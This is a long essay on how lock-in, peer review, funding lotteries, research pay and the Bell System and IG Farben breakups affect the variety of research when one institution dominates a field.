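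In the simplest version, all users have the same preferences. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more to each later one, while B is worth 8 to its first user and 3 more to each later one. The first user chooses A. The second does too, because A is now worth 11 and B is still worth 8, and the gap widens with each user after that. If everyone had chosen B, the first user would have been worse off, the second equally well off, and every later user better off, but no individual user has a reason to choose B first.

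Arthur's main model adds chance. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each user chooses once, after seeing how good the technologies have become. At first, users choose the technology they naturally prefer, so the lead drifts back and forth at random. But if either technology gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the natural preference for the other, and everyone chooses it from then on.

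One technology wins once its lead in users exceeds the strength of the preference for the other divided by the improvement each user adds. If a preference is worth as much as ten earlier adoptions, for example, a lead of 11 is enough. With equal preferences on both sides, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and a winner emerges after 121 choices on average. An observer who knew everything about the technologies and users except the order in which the users arrived could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

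Once that has happened, a small subsidy for the losing technology changes nothing, because the gap keeps growing. Arthur concluded that a modest push can decide the outcome early on but is wasted later. This result requires that improvement continues. If both technologies eventually stop getting better, they may be able to share the market.

Arthur's examples include the steam car. Petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Because this was a design study rather than a road test, it cannot show that steam would have been as good after 70 years of development. As with Livermore's magnetic mirror, the best evidence would have come from continuing the work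 that was abandoned.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether markets stay with a wrong choice when people could know it is wrong and correct it. This is a fair test for claims that a market has failed, since somebody could usually profit from correcting a known error. It is less reassuring about research, because neither the funder who dropped B nor anyone else knows that B was better.

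Arthur's users think only of themselves, which leaves open whether a central authority that considered the whole future would do better. The economist Robin Cowan studied this question in a doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, and published on it in 1991. In Cowan's model, a central authority chooses one technology in each period, without knowing at first how good each one is. Using a technology produces a benefit, improves the technology and gives the authority information about its merits. The authority chooses so as to maximise the expected total benefit over all periods, with later benefits counting for less.

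Cowan found that the authority does better on average than a free market. One technology still takes over eventually, though, and even with complete control the authority cannot guarantee that the better one wins. The worked example suggests why. A funder that waits until failures outnumber successes by k still drops the better approach with probability (3/7)ᵏ, which never reaches zero. At some point another trial costs more than the information is worth, so an optimal policy accepts some risk of a permanent mistake.

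Increasing returns make the mistake harder to reverse because Cowan's authority eventually settles on one technology for good. By then, the favourite has improved so much that even poor results from it would not justify starting again with the other. Without increasing returns, disappointing results from the favourite could always lead the authority back to a rival. Simulations supported two further conjectures, that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and that they make the worse technology more likely to win. Cowan's case study was the light-water nuclear reactor.

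For a sole institution, Cowan's result means that a wrong choice does not prove bad management. It also implies that patience is most valuable when an approach improves quickly with use, because an early lead may then reflect little more than which one was tried first. A fair comparison has to give the other approach some time to improve too. The problem is acute for a frontier AI lab that compares a new method with one it has tuned for years.

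### A simulated central funder

Many fields offer thousands of possible projects rather than just two approaches. In 2009 the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modeled such a field as a landscape. Each point on a grid is a possible project, similar projects are close together, and height represents the significance of what a project would discover. Scientists move across the grid looking for hills whose locations they don't know. Weisberg and Muldoon found that "mavericks", who avoid ground that others have covered, did much better than "followers", who go where others have succeeded. They still recommended a mixture of the two, because mavericks' work may be more expensive.

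*Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) reports that several authors later found problems in the model and its code, and that corrected versions sometimes led to different conclusions about the value of mixing strategies. It is also unclear how a community would maintain the right mixture even if it knew what that was. This is one reason to look at funders, who can change the mixture directly.

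Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a single central funder to the landscape. The landscape is a 100-by-100 grid of possible projects with 100 randomly placed hills, where height represents a project's significance. About 50 scientists are funded at a time, and each grant lasts two to seven years. When a grant ends, the project's significance is added to the field's total, and the scientist applies to move to the highest neighbouring point. Newcomers also apply, from random places on the grid, and about a fifth of applicants succeed. Avin compares four rules for choosing among applicants.

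| Avin's name for the rule | Who receives the grants |
|---|---|
| Best | Applicants with the most significant projects, as an all-knowing funder would judge them |
| Best visible | Applicants with the most significant projects among those close to past or present work |
| Lotto | Applicants drawn at random |
| Oldboys | The original scientists, with no newcomers |

The "best" rule is an unattainable benchmark. The "best visible" rule represents peer review of proposals. The simulated reviewers judge a project perfectly if it is within two steps of work that somebody has done, and reject it if it is further away. Avin chose this distance partly to match a trial of how real reviewers score novel proposals.

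The landscape changes as the scientists work. Repeating a completed project has no significance. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill at a random place, which represents a new avenue of research. Each simulation covered 50 years, and Avin averaged five runs for each rule.

On large landscapes, the lottery produced more significant research than choosing projects by visible merit. When the model included all the changes to the landscape, the lottery did about as well as the all-knowing funder. Peer review kept scientists near hills they already knew, where the best projects were running out, while new hills usually appeared where reviewers could not see them. In an earlier version, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the lottery did slightly worse than both realistic alternatives on a 50 by 50 grid because it ignored useful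 information, but much better than both on a 500 by 500 grid.

Avin then tried a compromise called "triage", in which half the money goes to the best visible projects and half goes by lottery to projects that reviewers cannot judge. This also did well on large landscapes. When reviewers could see two or three steps, the pure lottery beat peer review based on visible merit. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further, but triage still outperformed it even when they could see four or five steps.

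The results support some random funding in a broad field with many affordable projects, but they depend heavily on how the simulated landscape changes. Avin acknowledges that the model favours variety, because discoveries reduce the value of nearby projects and create opportunities that may be far away. If new opportunities mostly appeared next to old ones, peer review would do better. Five runs per rule is also too few to be very reliable, since each run has a new random landscape.

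The model's other simplifications could bias its results in either direction. It treats all researchers as equally able, so a lottery never passes over an exceptional one. Researchers do not share findings until a grant ends, and they gain no advantage from experience. Projects differ in only two dimensions, far fewer than in reality. For lock-in, the most important omission is the damage that neglect does to an area of research. In the model, a newcomer can start on an empty part of the grid at no extra cost, even if nobody has worked there for decades. A frontier with three or four very expensive approaches also resembles the small landscape, or the choice between A and B, more than it resembles a grid of 10,000 projects.

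Sakamoto examined where the newcomers come from. In the model, a scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves the field. The replacement either comes from another discipline and starts at a random place, or comes from an existing laboratory in the field and starts where that laboratory is. Part of the money goes to the five most successful of the 20 scientists. The rest goes either to five scientists chosen by lottery or to all 20 equally, as baseline funding. Sakamoto averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

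A mixture of competitive and other funding often worked best, as Avin had found. When all newcomers came from outside, it made little difference whether the non-competitive part was a lottery or an equal share. But when they all came from existing laboratories, equal funding did clearly better except in the very short run, because the lottery was so irregular that people working on unpopular subjects soon left, and their replacements joined the groups that remained. Equal funding kept its advantage as long as fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from other disciplines. Above that level, the lottery did slightly better.

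Sakamoto derives a formula for how long a scientist in an unpromising area can expect to last without winning competitive money. If 60% of the budget is competitive, the formula gives about three rounds under the lottery and ten under equal funding, although the non-competitive budget is the same in both cases. Those extra rounds serve the same purpose as the patient funder's extra trials of B. A sole institution that trains most of its own recruits probably resembles the closed field, so it may protect minority approaches better by giving each a small, steady budget than by making occasional large grants.

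The calculation assumes that any sum of money buys a proportional amount of research. Sakamoto notes that this is unlikely to hold for very small grants, and it did not hold for Livermore's full-size mirror machine.

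## Experiments and comparisons on how funders treat new ideas

In Avin's simulation, peer reviewers reject any project too far from existing work. Real reviewers are less strict. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers in a real grant competition for ideas about endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and gave each one 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

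A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose with novelty at the low end but fell sharply among the most novel fifth of proposals. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, presentation and the applicant's record.

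This is weaker evidence than the experimental design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and the estimate uses only the 72 proposals from inside the university. Without controls, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers doubt that some overlooked difference between proposals explains the estimate, because adding controls generally made it more negative. But the awards depended on raw average scores, in which novelty made little difference.

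The researchers favor the explanation that experts misread very new ideas because they judge them with mental models built for familiar ones. They concede that novel proposals may be worse on average, which remains untested because nobody carried out all 150 projects.

Random assignment does support their other result. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. This could slightly help a minority approach in a sole institution, where most reviewers would specialise in the favourite approach and therefore be hard on each other's proposals. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.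 Reviewers on those committees knew the applicants' names, and applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win funding. A lab's internal reviews probably resemble the NIH committees more closely, because employees usually know whose work they are reviewing.

### Disagreement among reviewers

Reviewers in the medical school experiment disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If they undervalued novelty, they shared that error, so adding more similar reviewers would not have corrected it.

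Other errors vary greatly between reviewers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews a study in which Graves and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian grant applications. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% would have lost in some of the samples. Only 9% of all applications won in every sample. A second funder with different reviewers would therefore help many applicants near the funding line, as Sah and Stiglitz's model implies.

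A sole institution could imitate a second funder by letting one reviewer overrule the others. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017 by allowing each reviewer to guarantee funding for one proposal. In its 2027 budget request, the US National Science Foundation proposes trials of this approach, known as a golden ticket. Supporters believe that one enthusiastic reviewer may see something that an average score hides.

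Wang tested whether one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm is a good reason to accept a paper, using 10,625 papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing those with the highest average scores would have added papers that ranked, on average, 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Papers with a lone enthusiast did about as well as rejected papers picked at random.

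This is evidence against golden tickets, but not a direct test of them. The ICLR reviewers gave high scores freely, whereas a reviewer with only one ticket has a reason to use it carefully. Average citations are also a poor measure of how well reviewers find the rare paper that opens up a new approach, and Wang could verify later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. The simplest way for an institution to avoid discarding good conventional work may be to fund more of the runners-up. When an American stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual funding cutoff, Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between those grants and 458 above the cutoff.

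Another option is to remove the panel's veto. At ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, programme directors see reviewers' scores but make their own choices. Goldstein and Kearney found that these directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and those that reviewers described as creative, with no significant loss in short-term performance. One organisation can apparently get some variety by letting several officials make their own choices.

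### Lotteries run by real funders

Several funders now choose proposals partly by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among those whose reviewers set a minimum standard and then draw lots among the proposals that meet it. A proposal that reviewers misunderstand may never reach these draws, whereas Avin's simulated lottery could fund projects that reviewers were unable to judge.

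The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a draw to award its small research grants since 2022. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and that about 60% of them pass the quality threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison and estimated the increase at about 500 applicants a year. The increase would matter for lock-in if some of the new applicants had ideas they expected an ordinary panel to reject, but neither source reports whether they did.

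The British Academy said it would continue its partial randomisation trial until 2028 (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). The grants last up to two years, so the first three years were too short to assess the resulting research.

In 2024, a German foundation that funds innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review. It received 6,033 short expressions of interest and drew 500 at random to be developed into full proposals, from which reviewers chose 152 projects. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the process took €4.2 million worth of people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Women received about 47% of awards, up from 38% in 2022, but the foundation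 used a first-come, first-served system in 2022, so the comparison is not with ordinary peer review. Luebber and colleagues did not measure the novelty of the winning projects. Reviewers still rejected about two-thirds of the full proposals, so any prejudice against unfamiliar ideas could still have affected which projects won.

In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) argues that supporters of lotteries overestimate how many projects are too isolated for anyone to judge. A technique developed for one purpose is often useful for others. For example, when the biologists George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied the link between genes and enzymes in a mould, they chose nutrients that also interested food companies. If Bedessem is right, an institution could ask people in neighbouring fields to look for value that its own panel has missed.

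That may be more practical at an expensive frontier. A lottery can spread money across approaches when there are hundreds of small grants, but if there is only enough money for one large machine, it just chooses one approach at random.

### Pay and funding that tolerate early failure

Reviewers can choose only among ideas that researchers propose, and researchers may avoid risky ones if failure will cost them their income. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) studied this effect with a simulated lemonade stand, which participants ran for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. The default location was the business district, but the best strategy was to sell at the school with a suitable recipe.

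InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes an experiment in which Ederer and Manso paid three groups differently over 20 rounds. One group received a fixed wage, and a second received half the profits from all 20 rounds. The third received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, so failure in the first ten did not reduce its pay. This third group explored more and was more likely to discover the best strategy than either of the others. Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of dismissal after poor early results could discourage innovation, and that severance pay reduced this effect.

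The main groups had only about 50 people each. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment in China and the United States, titled *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* Their registry entry, last updated in March 2026, lists the study as ongoing and gives no results.

Ederer and Manso knew the best strategy in their game and could choose a grace period long enough for people to find it, but a research director does not know whether a new approach needs two years or twenty. Dismissal is also more serious under a sole institution than in a game or a competitive field, because a researcher who loses the job may have to leave the field. Such an institution would probably need to offer researchers more security to make them as willing to explore.

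The best comparison among working scientists involves two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, appoints biomedical researchers for several years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years, and is harder to renew after a failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of early-career prizes who still needed grants from the NIH or other funders. The study excluded people with no close counterpart, then weighted the remaining prize winners to resemble the Howard Hughes scientists in characteristics such as career age, gender, past funding and number of highly cited papers.

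An appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier work, which is hard to explain if the institute had merely picked people who were about to succeed. Their later papers shared fewer keywords with their earlier ones, so they had apparently moved further into new subjects.

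The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. For the first three, the two groups performed about equally well, so the institute would have seen no benefit if it had judged the programme by its papers at that point.

The selection was not random, though, and the jury may have been good at spotting people who were ready to explore. The Howard Hughes scientists also had much more funding, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the combination of generous funding, freedom and patience than for any one of them.

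NIH reviewers gave worse scores to proposals from Howard Hughes scientists than to those from the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues consider this consistent with NIH review discouraging exploration, but note that scientists with secure funding may put less effort into applications. If the first explanation is right, some of the new research depended on a second funder with different standards. A sole institution could offer some of its staff the Howard Hughes terms, but it would have to protect that programme from managers who preferred the NIH's standards.

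Researchers can sometimes get around a funder's judgement. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, but they approved his grant because they liked two other projects in the application. Capecchi spent almost all his effort on the project they disliked. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." People remember this case because it succeeded, but it also shows the value of loose control. If an institution assigned machine time or computing power project by project, researchers would find it much harder to redirect resources in this way.

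### Sharing results within a group

Experiments with small groups have produced conflicting evidence on whether people search better when everyone sees everyone else's results. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked participants to guess numbers, scored the guesses with a hidden formula, and showed each participant the guesses and scores of some or all of the others. When the scores had a single peak, groups in which everyone saw all the guesses found it fastest. When a good but inferior answer could draw people away from the best one, groups in which participants saw fewer of the others' guesses did better.

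Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, found the opposite in a more complicated game. Sixteen players searched a map for oil, and each could see the results of three others. Groups did better when their connections let news reach everyone quickly, even though the map had several misleading peaks. But fully connected groups did worse in the Derex and Boyd experiment described earlier.

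The tasks differed in what a group lost by copying. A player in the oil game could copy a good location and later try any other point on the map. In Derex and Boyd's task, the best technologies combined two separate lines of development, so a group that had all copied one line was missing the other. Frontier research is more like Derex and Boyd's task when an approach needs its own instruments and trained people, and more like the oil game when a team can switch approaches by running different software. The experiments were short games with volunteers, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of its effect in a large institution.

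Sharing people and methods can also make findings less reliable. In *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against large automated experiments that measured many such effects in the same way. According to *Centralization and Scientific Progress*, papers with overlapping authors were more likely to agree with each other, but claims from more centralised communities were less likely to match the automated results.

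Danchev and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, arguing that separate teams with different methods are less likely to repeat the same mistake. They observed existing communities rather than assigning scientists to them, so differences between the topics could explain part of the result. Their study also concerns whether individual findings are true, a narrower question than whether a field has chosen the right approach. Still, the result gives a sole institution reason for caution when several of its own teams, sharing staff, methods and software, agree that a rival approach does not work.

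### After a leading scientist dies

A dominant scientist can discourage alternatives even without controlling the budget. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared the narrow subfields in which each had recently published with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

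Azoulay and colleagues found that after a scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other people published 8.6% more. The extra papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from scientists new to the subfield, and existing competitors within it did not take the lead.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. But fewer outsiders entered when surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, and there was suggestive evidence that fewer also entered subfields that relied on a narrow set of techniques.

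If reputation alone can keep people away, a research director who also controls salaries and equipment could plausibly have a stronger effect. But replacing the director of a sole institution might achieve less than a leader's death did in these life science subfields, because the newcomers there already had careers elsewhere and could bring in ideas the leader had not approved. A sole institution would have to recruit such people from other fields and give them the means to work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a field may consist of only a few large teams.

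## What happened to innovation when Bell lost its exclusive position

The scientists in those comparisons could usually turn to another funder or employer. American telephone engineers had much less choice because AT&T ran most of the telephone system. In the early 1970s, AT&T's operating companies provided over 85% of local service and its Long Lines division over 85% of long-distance service. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the equipment market, and Bell Laboratories did research for the whole group. Together these companies formed the Bell System, which had about a million employees in 1974.

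The US government weakened Bell's exclusive position twice. In 1956 it required Bell to license its patents but left the company intact, and in 1984 it separated the local telephone networks from the rest of the company. Each change affected some technologies much more than others, so economists can use the less affected ones for comparison.

### Free patents in 1956

The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied against a breakup. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Because of Bell's wartime work and basic research, 58% of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

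Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies and compared how much later work built on each set. They found a lasting increase in work that built on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they estimated that other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more often in the first five years. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% for large, established companies. The number of new patents in the affected fields also rose by 25% compared with similar fields, so companies were not just citing Bell more freely.

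A free licence did little for telephone makers because it did not bring them customers. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries, newcomers could use Bell's inventions and sell the results to anyone. These newcomers also knew that Bell could not enter their markets, so the study cannot fully separate the benefit of free patents from the benefit of keeping Bell out.

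Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, later called the lawsuit against Bell one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. Bell had invented the transistor, but it did not control who could buy one. This suggests that sharing knowledge helps outsiders most when knowledge is the main thing they lack. If they also need the dominant institution's network or machines, they may be unable to pursue a different approach even with access to every patent.

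### The 1984 breakup

The government sued again in 1974, accusing Bell of using its local networks to shut out rival equipment makers and long-distance carriers. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to a breakup that took effect on 1 January 1984. The local operating companies became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, which could buy equipment from anyone and had to give all long-distance carriers equal access. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

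Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated the breakup's effect on patenting using difference-in-differences. Because patenting can rise for many reasons, this method compares the change in affected technologies with the change in similar unaffected ones. For example, if patents in a field where Bell was active rose from 75 to 105 a year while patents in a similar unaffected field rose from 55 to 71, the method would attribute the difference between the increases of 30 and 16, or 14 patents a year, to the breakup. This is valid only if patents in both fields would have risen by the same amount without the breakup.

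Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a technology as affected by the breakup if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared affected technologies with others in the same branch of the patent classification. Patenting in the two groups followed very similar trends from 1970 until the breakup was announced, which makes it more plausible that the trends would have stayed similar without it. After the announcement, American inventors filed 19.0% more patents a year in the affected technologies than expected from the comparison group. That is 14.2 extra patents a year per branch, or about 1,065 a year across all 75 branches.

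Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase in patenting. About 63% of it came from applicants who had filed patents before 1981, and half came from applicants already active in the same branch. The breakup worked quickly partly because there were already many capable outsiders. If one institution employed nearly everyone who understood its field, ending its control would probably achieve less at first.

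Companies may also have become more likely to patent a given invention, especially after a new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore examined research and development (R&D) spending at 78 companies outside the Bell System. Telecommunications companies increased this spending, as a share of sales, by about 1.6 percentage points more than companies in related industries, which suggests that at least part of the rise in patents reflected more research. Excluding software and data patents, which other legal changes might have increased, still left a 16.1% increase in patents.

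In one robustness check, Watzinger and Schnitzer used the older US patent classification and kept the cutoff at five Bell patents. The estimated effect was close to zero, although lower cutoffs gave positive results. The comparison could also overstate the gain if engineers moved into telecommunications from the comparison technologies, because their patents would raise the count in telecommunications and lower it in the comparison group. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

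### What happened to Bell's own patents

To estimate how the breakup affected Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared its successors with a synthetic control, a weighted average of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%) chosen to resemble Bell's earlier patenting. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this control, a gap equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. This may overstate the breakup's effect, because the government dropped an antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, and IBM may have patented more as a result.

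Bell's successors produced about 16 more patents a year in the most-cited tenth of their field than a similar comparison predicted. But when Watzinger and Schnitzer measured importance by the stock market's reaction to each patent instead of by citations, the number of top patents fell by 22 a year. Both measures have problems here, because the boom in telecommunications patents created more opportunities for citation, and new competition may have made good inventions less valuable to their owners.

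Schnitzer and Watzinger think Bell had been reluctant to replace its own products, as Arrow's replacement effect would predict. In a summary of their work, they point out that AT&T offered only black telephones for seven decades. Finnish customers also had mobile phones two years before Americans did, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies. These examples concern what Bell chose to sell, and it could be slow to introduce new products even while its laboratory explored widely.

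### Did the field become more varied?

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured variety with the finest categories of the patent classification. For example, the group for data-switching networks has separate subgroups for bus, loop and star networks. For each year before and after the breakup, they counted the subgroups in which somebody filed at least one patent.

| Outcome in affected technologies | Change relative to similar technologies | 95% interval |
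|---|---|---|
| Patents by US inventors | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| The same, without Bell's patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Active subgroups | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |
| The same, without Bell's patents | +8.9% | 3.9% to 14.9% |
| Similarity of patent texts to those of the previous five years | −4.8% | −10.6% to +1.1% |

The number of active subgroups rose by 7.0%, or by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents. However, this number tends to rise with the number of patents, even if inventors are no more adventurous than before. Before the breakup, the affected technologies had about one active subgroup for every three patents. The extra patents added only about one for every eight, so most of them went into lines of work that somebody was already pursuing.

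This matters less for lock-in than it may seem, because an approach can survive with only one serious backer. Together, more companies explored a wider range of technologies, whether or not each company was more original. The bigger limitation is that subgroups are very narrow. Automatic redialling has its own subgroup, so the count can rise because of extra telephone features as easily as because of rival ways of building a network.

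The other measures give weaker evidence of a change in direction. The text of patents became 4.8% less similar to earlier patents, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no change. Inventors cited Bell's patents less, in absolute numbers and as a share of all citations, but part of that decline could reflect the smaller number of new Bell patents.

Watzinger and Schnitzer's data support the claim that the field covered more technical ground once outsiders could reach customers. They draw a broader conclusion, that Bell had tried too few approaches compared with what a competitive industry would have tried. The data do not show that Bell had rejected a better way of building a telephone system.

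### Standard Oil and IG Farben

Bell might be an exception, and there are few other breakups to compare it with. Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied Standard Oil, which had used its pipelines and railway contracts to keep rivals out of oil refining and exploration. The courts split it into 34 companies in 1911. Patents in oil-related technologies then rose by 14.9% compared with similar technologies, with an interval from 5.3% to 24.6%.

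That result is less convincing than the Bell estimate. The early patent records usually omit the owner's name, so Watzinger and Schnitzer could not tell which technologies Standard Oil had worked on. Instead, they chose technologies with at least one patent from the 1930s that had "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method could favour technologies that became important to the oil industry after 1911 for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

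The breakup of the German chemical company IG Farben is a different kind of test because it divided the research organisation itself. Several large companies had merged to form IG Farben in 1925, and its inventors produced up to 16.5% of German chemical patents. The Allies broke it up after the Second World War because of its role in the German war economy. By 1952 its main successors were BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, divided largely along the borders of the French, British and American occupation zones.

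Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 135 classes of chemical technology by how much the breakup of IG Farben reduced the concentration of patents among companies. Poege measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, which reaches 10,000 when one company holds all the patents. The main estimate implies 77% more patents, adjusted for quality, in a class where the breakup lowered the index by 200 points than in a class with no change. German companies unrelated to IG Farben drove the increase, although its successors also patented more.

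Poege argues that the successors' new research gave other companies ideas to build on. Companies that had worked on the same technologies as IG Farben increased their patenting. After accounting for this overlap in technology, Poege found that selling the same products as IG Farben made little clear difference. If the breakup had helped mainly by ending IG Farben's power to exclude rivals, the largest gains should have come from companies that had not been competing with it. The Bell and IG Farben cases may therefore have had similar results for different reasons.

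The most interesting finding for a sole institution is that the texts of new patents from IG Farben's three main successors became less alike after the breakup. The successors still worked in the same broad technology classes, and each had free licences to the old company's patents. IG Farben had already had at least 25 laboratories, many with overlapping work, and fairly decentralised management. Separate management was apparently followed by more variety than these internal divisions had produced, even though IG Farben's shareholders had received shares in every successor. However, three companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

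It is also hard to isolate the effect of any one change in post-war Germany, because the patent office closed from 1945 to 1947, bombing had damaged many cities, and the country was split in two. Poege controlled for several of these factors and found similar results. The timing also supports the finding, since patenting in the most affected classes pulled ahead only after 1952. Patent counts jumped immediately while average quality fell, which suggests that some companies were at first just patenting more readily. The quality-adjusted count rose gradually over the following years.

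### The case for the monopoly

Defenders of the old Bell System can point to the transistor (1947), information theory (1948), the solar cell (1954) and the Unix operating system (1969), all developed at its laboratory while AT&T had its monopoly. When two former Bell scientists shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physics for work done in 1969, Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009) counted 13 Bell scientists who had won a share of seven Nobel Prizes. By then the laboratory belonged to Alcatel-Lucent and was no longer a leading centre of basic physical science.

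There are good reasons to think the monopoly helped. Basic research is unpredictable, and Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with a broad range of technologies is more likely to find a use for whatever it discovers. Few companies had a broader range than Bell, which designed, made and ran a national telephone system. A monopolist also loses less to imitators. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined 800,000 papers from American companies and found that companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. A breakup that creates rivals and narrows each company's business could therefore weaken the case for long-range research, even if it increases the number of patents.

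Crandall recalls that when the government announced the breakup, many Americans feared Bell Labs would lose its ability to do basic research. This did not happen immediately. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found no major change in research staff or funding, but worried that competition would make AT&T more secretive and its funding less stable. In 1989, Fortune reported that AT&T's annual R&D budget had grown from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and that about 10% of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research.

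The decline is clearer in later years. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Bell Labs had shrunk considerably since 1984, although about 1,500 of its scientists still did basic research. AT&T then separated from its equipment business, which became Lucent, and the laboratory split again. A former employee who joined in 1973 and signs as jpl wrote that every such split had damaged the laboratory's critical mass. This is one person's recollection, but a patent count could easily miss such a loss.

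Watzinger and Schnitzer answer that researchers at Bell Labs did work between 1982 and 1990 that later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the leading prize in computer science. This is good evidence that the breakup did not immediately ruin the laboratory. But the period begins two years before the breakup took effect, and many of these researchers had probably joined under the monopoly. If Bell stopped hiring such people in the 1990s, it would take decades for a drop in prizes to show.

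### Whether patents can measure the loss

*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) found that scientists at large American companies published less between 1980 and 2007, while their companies patented more. Investors and acquiring companies also came to place less value on a company's scientific publications, but not on its patents.

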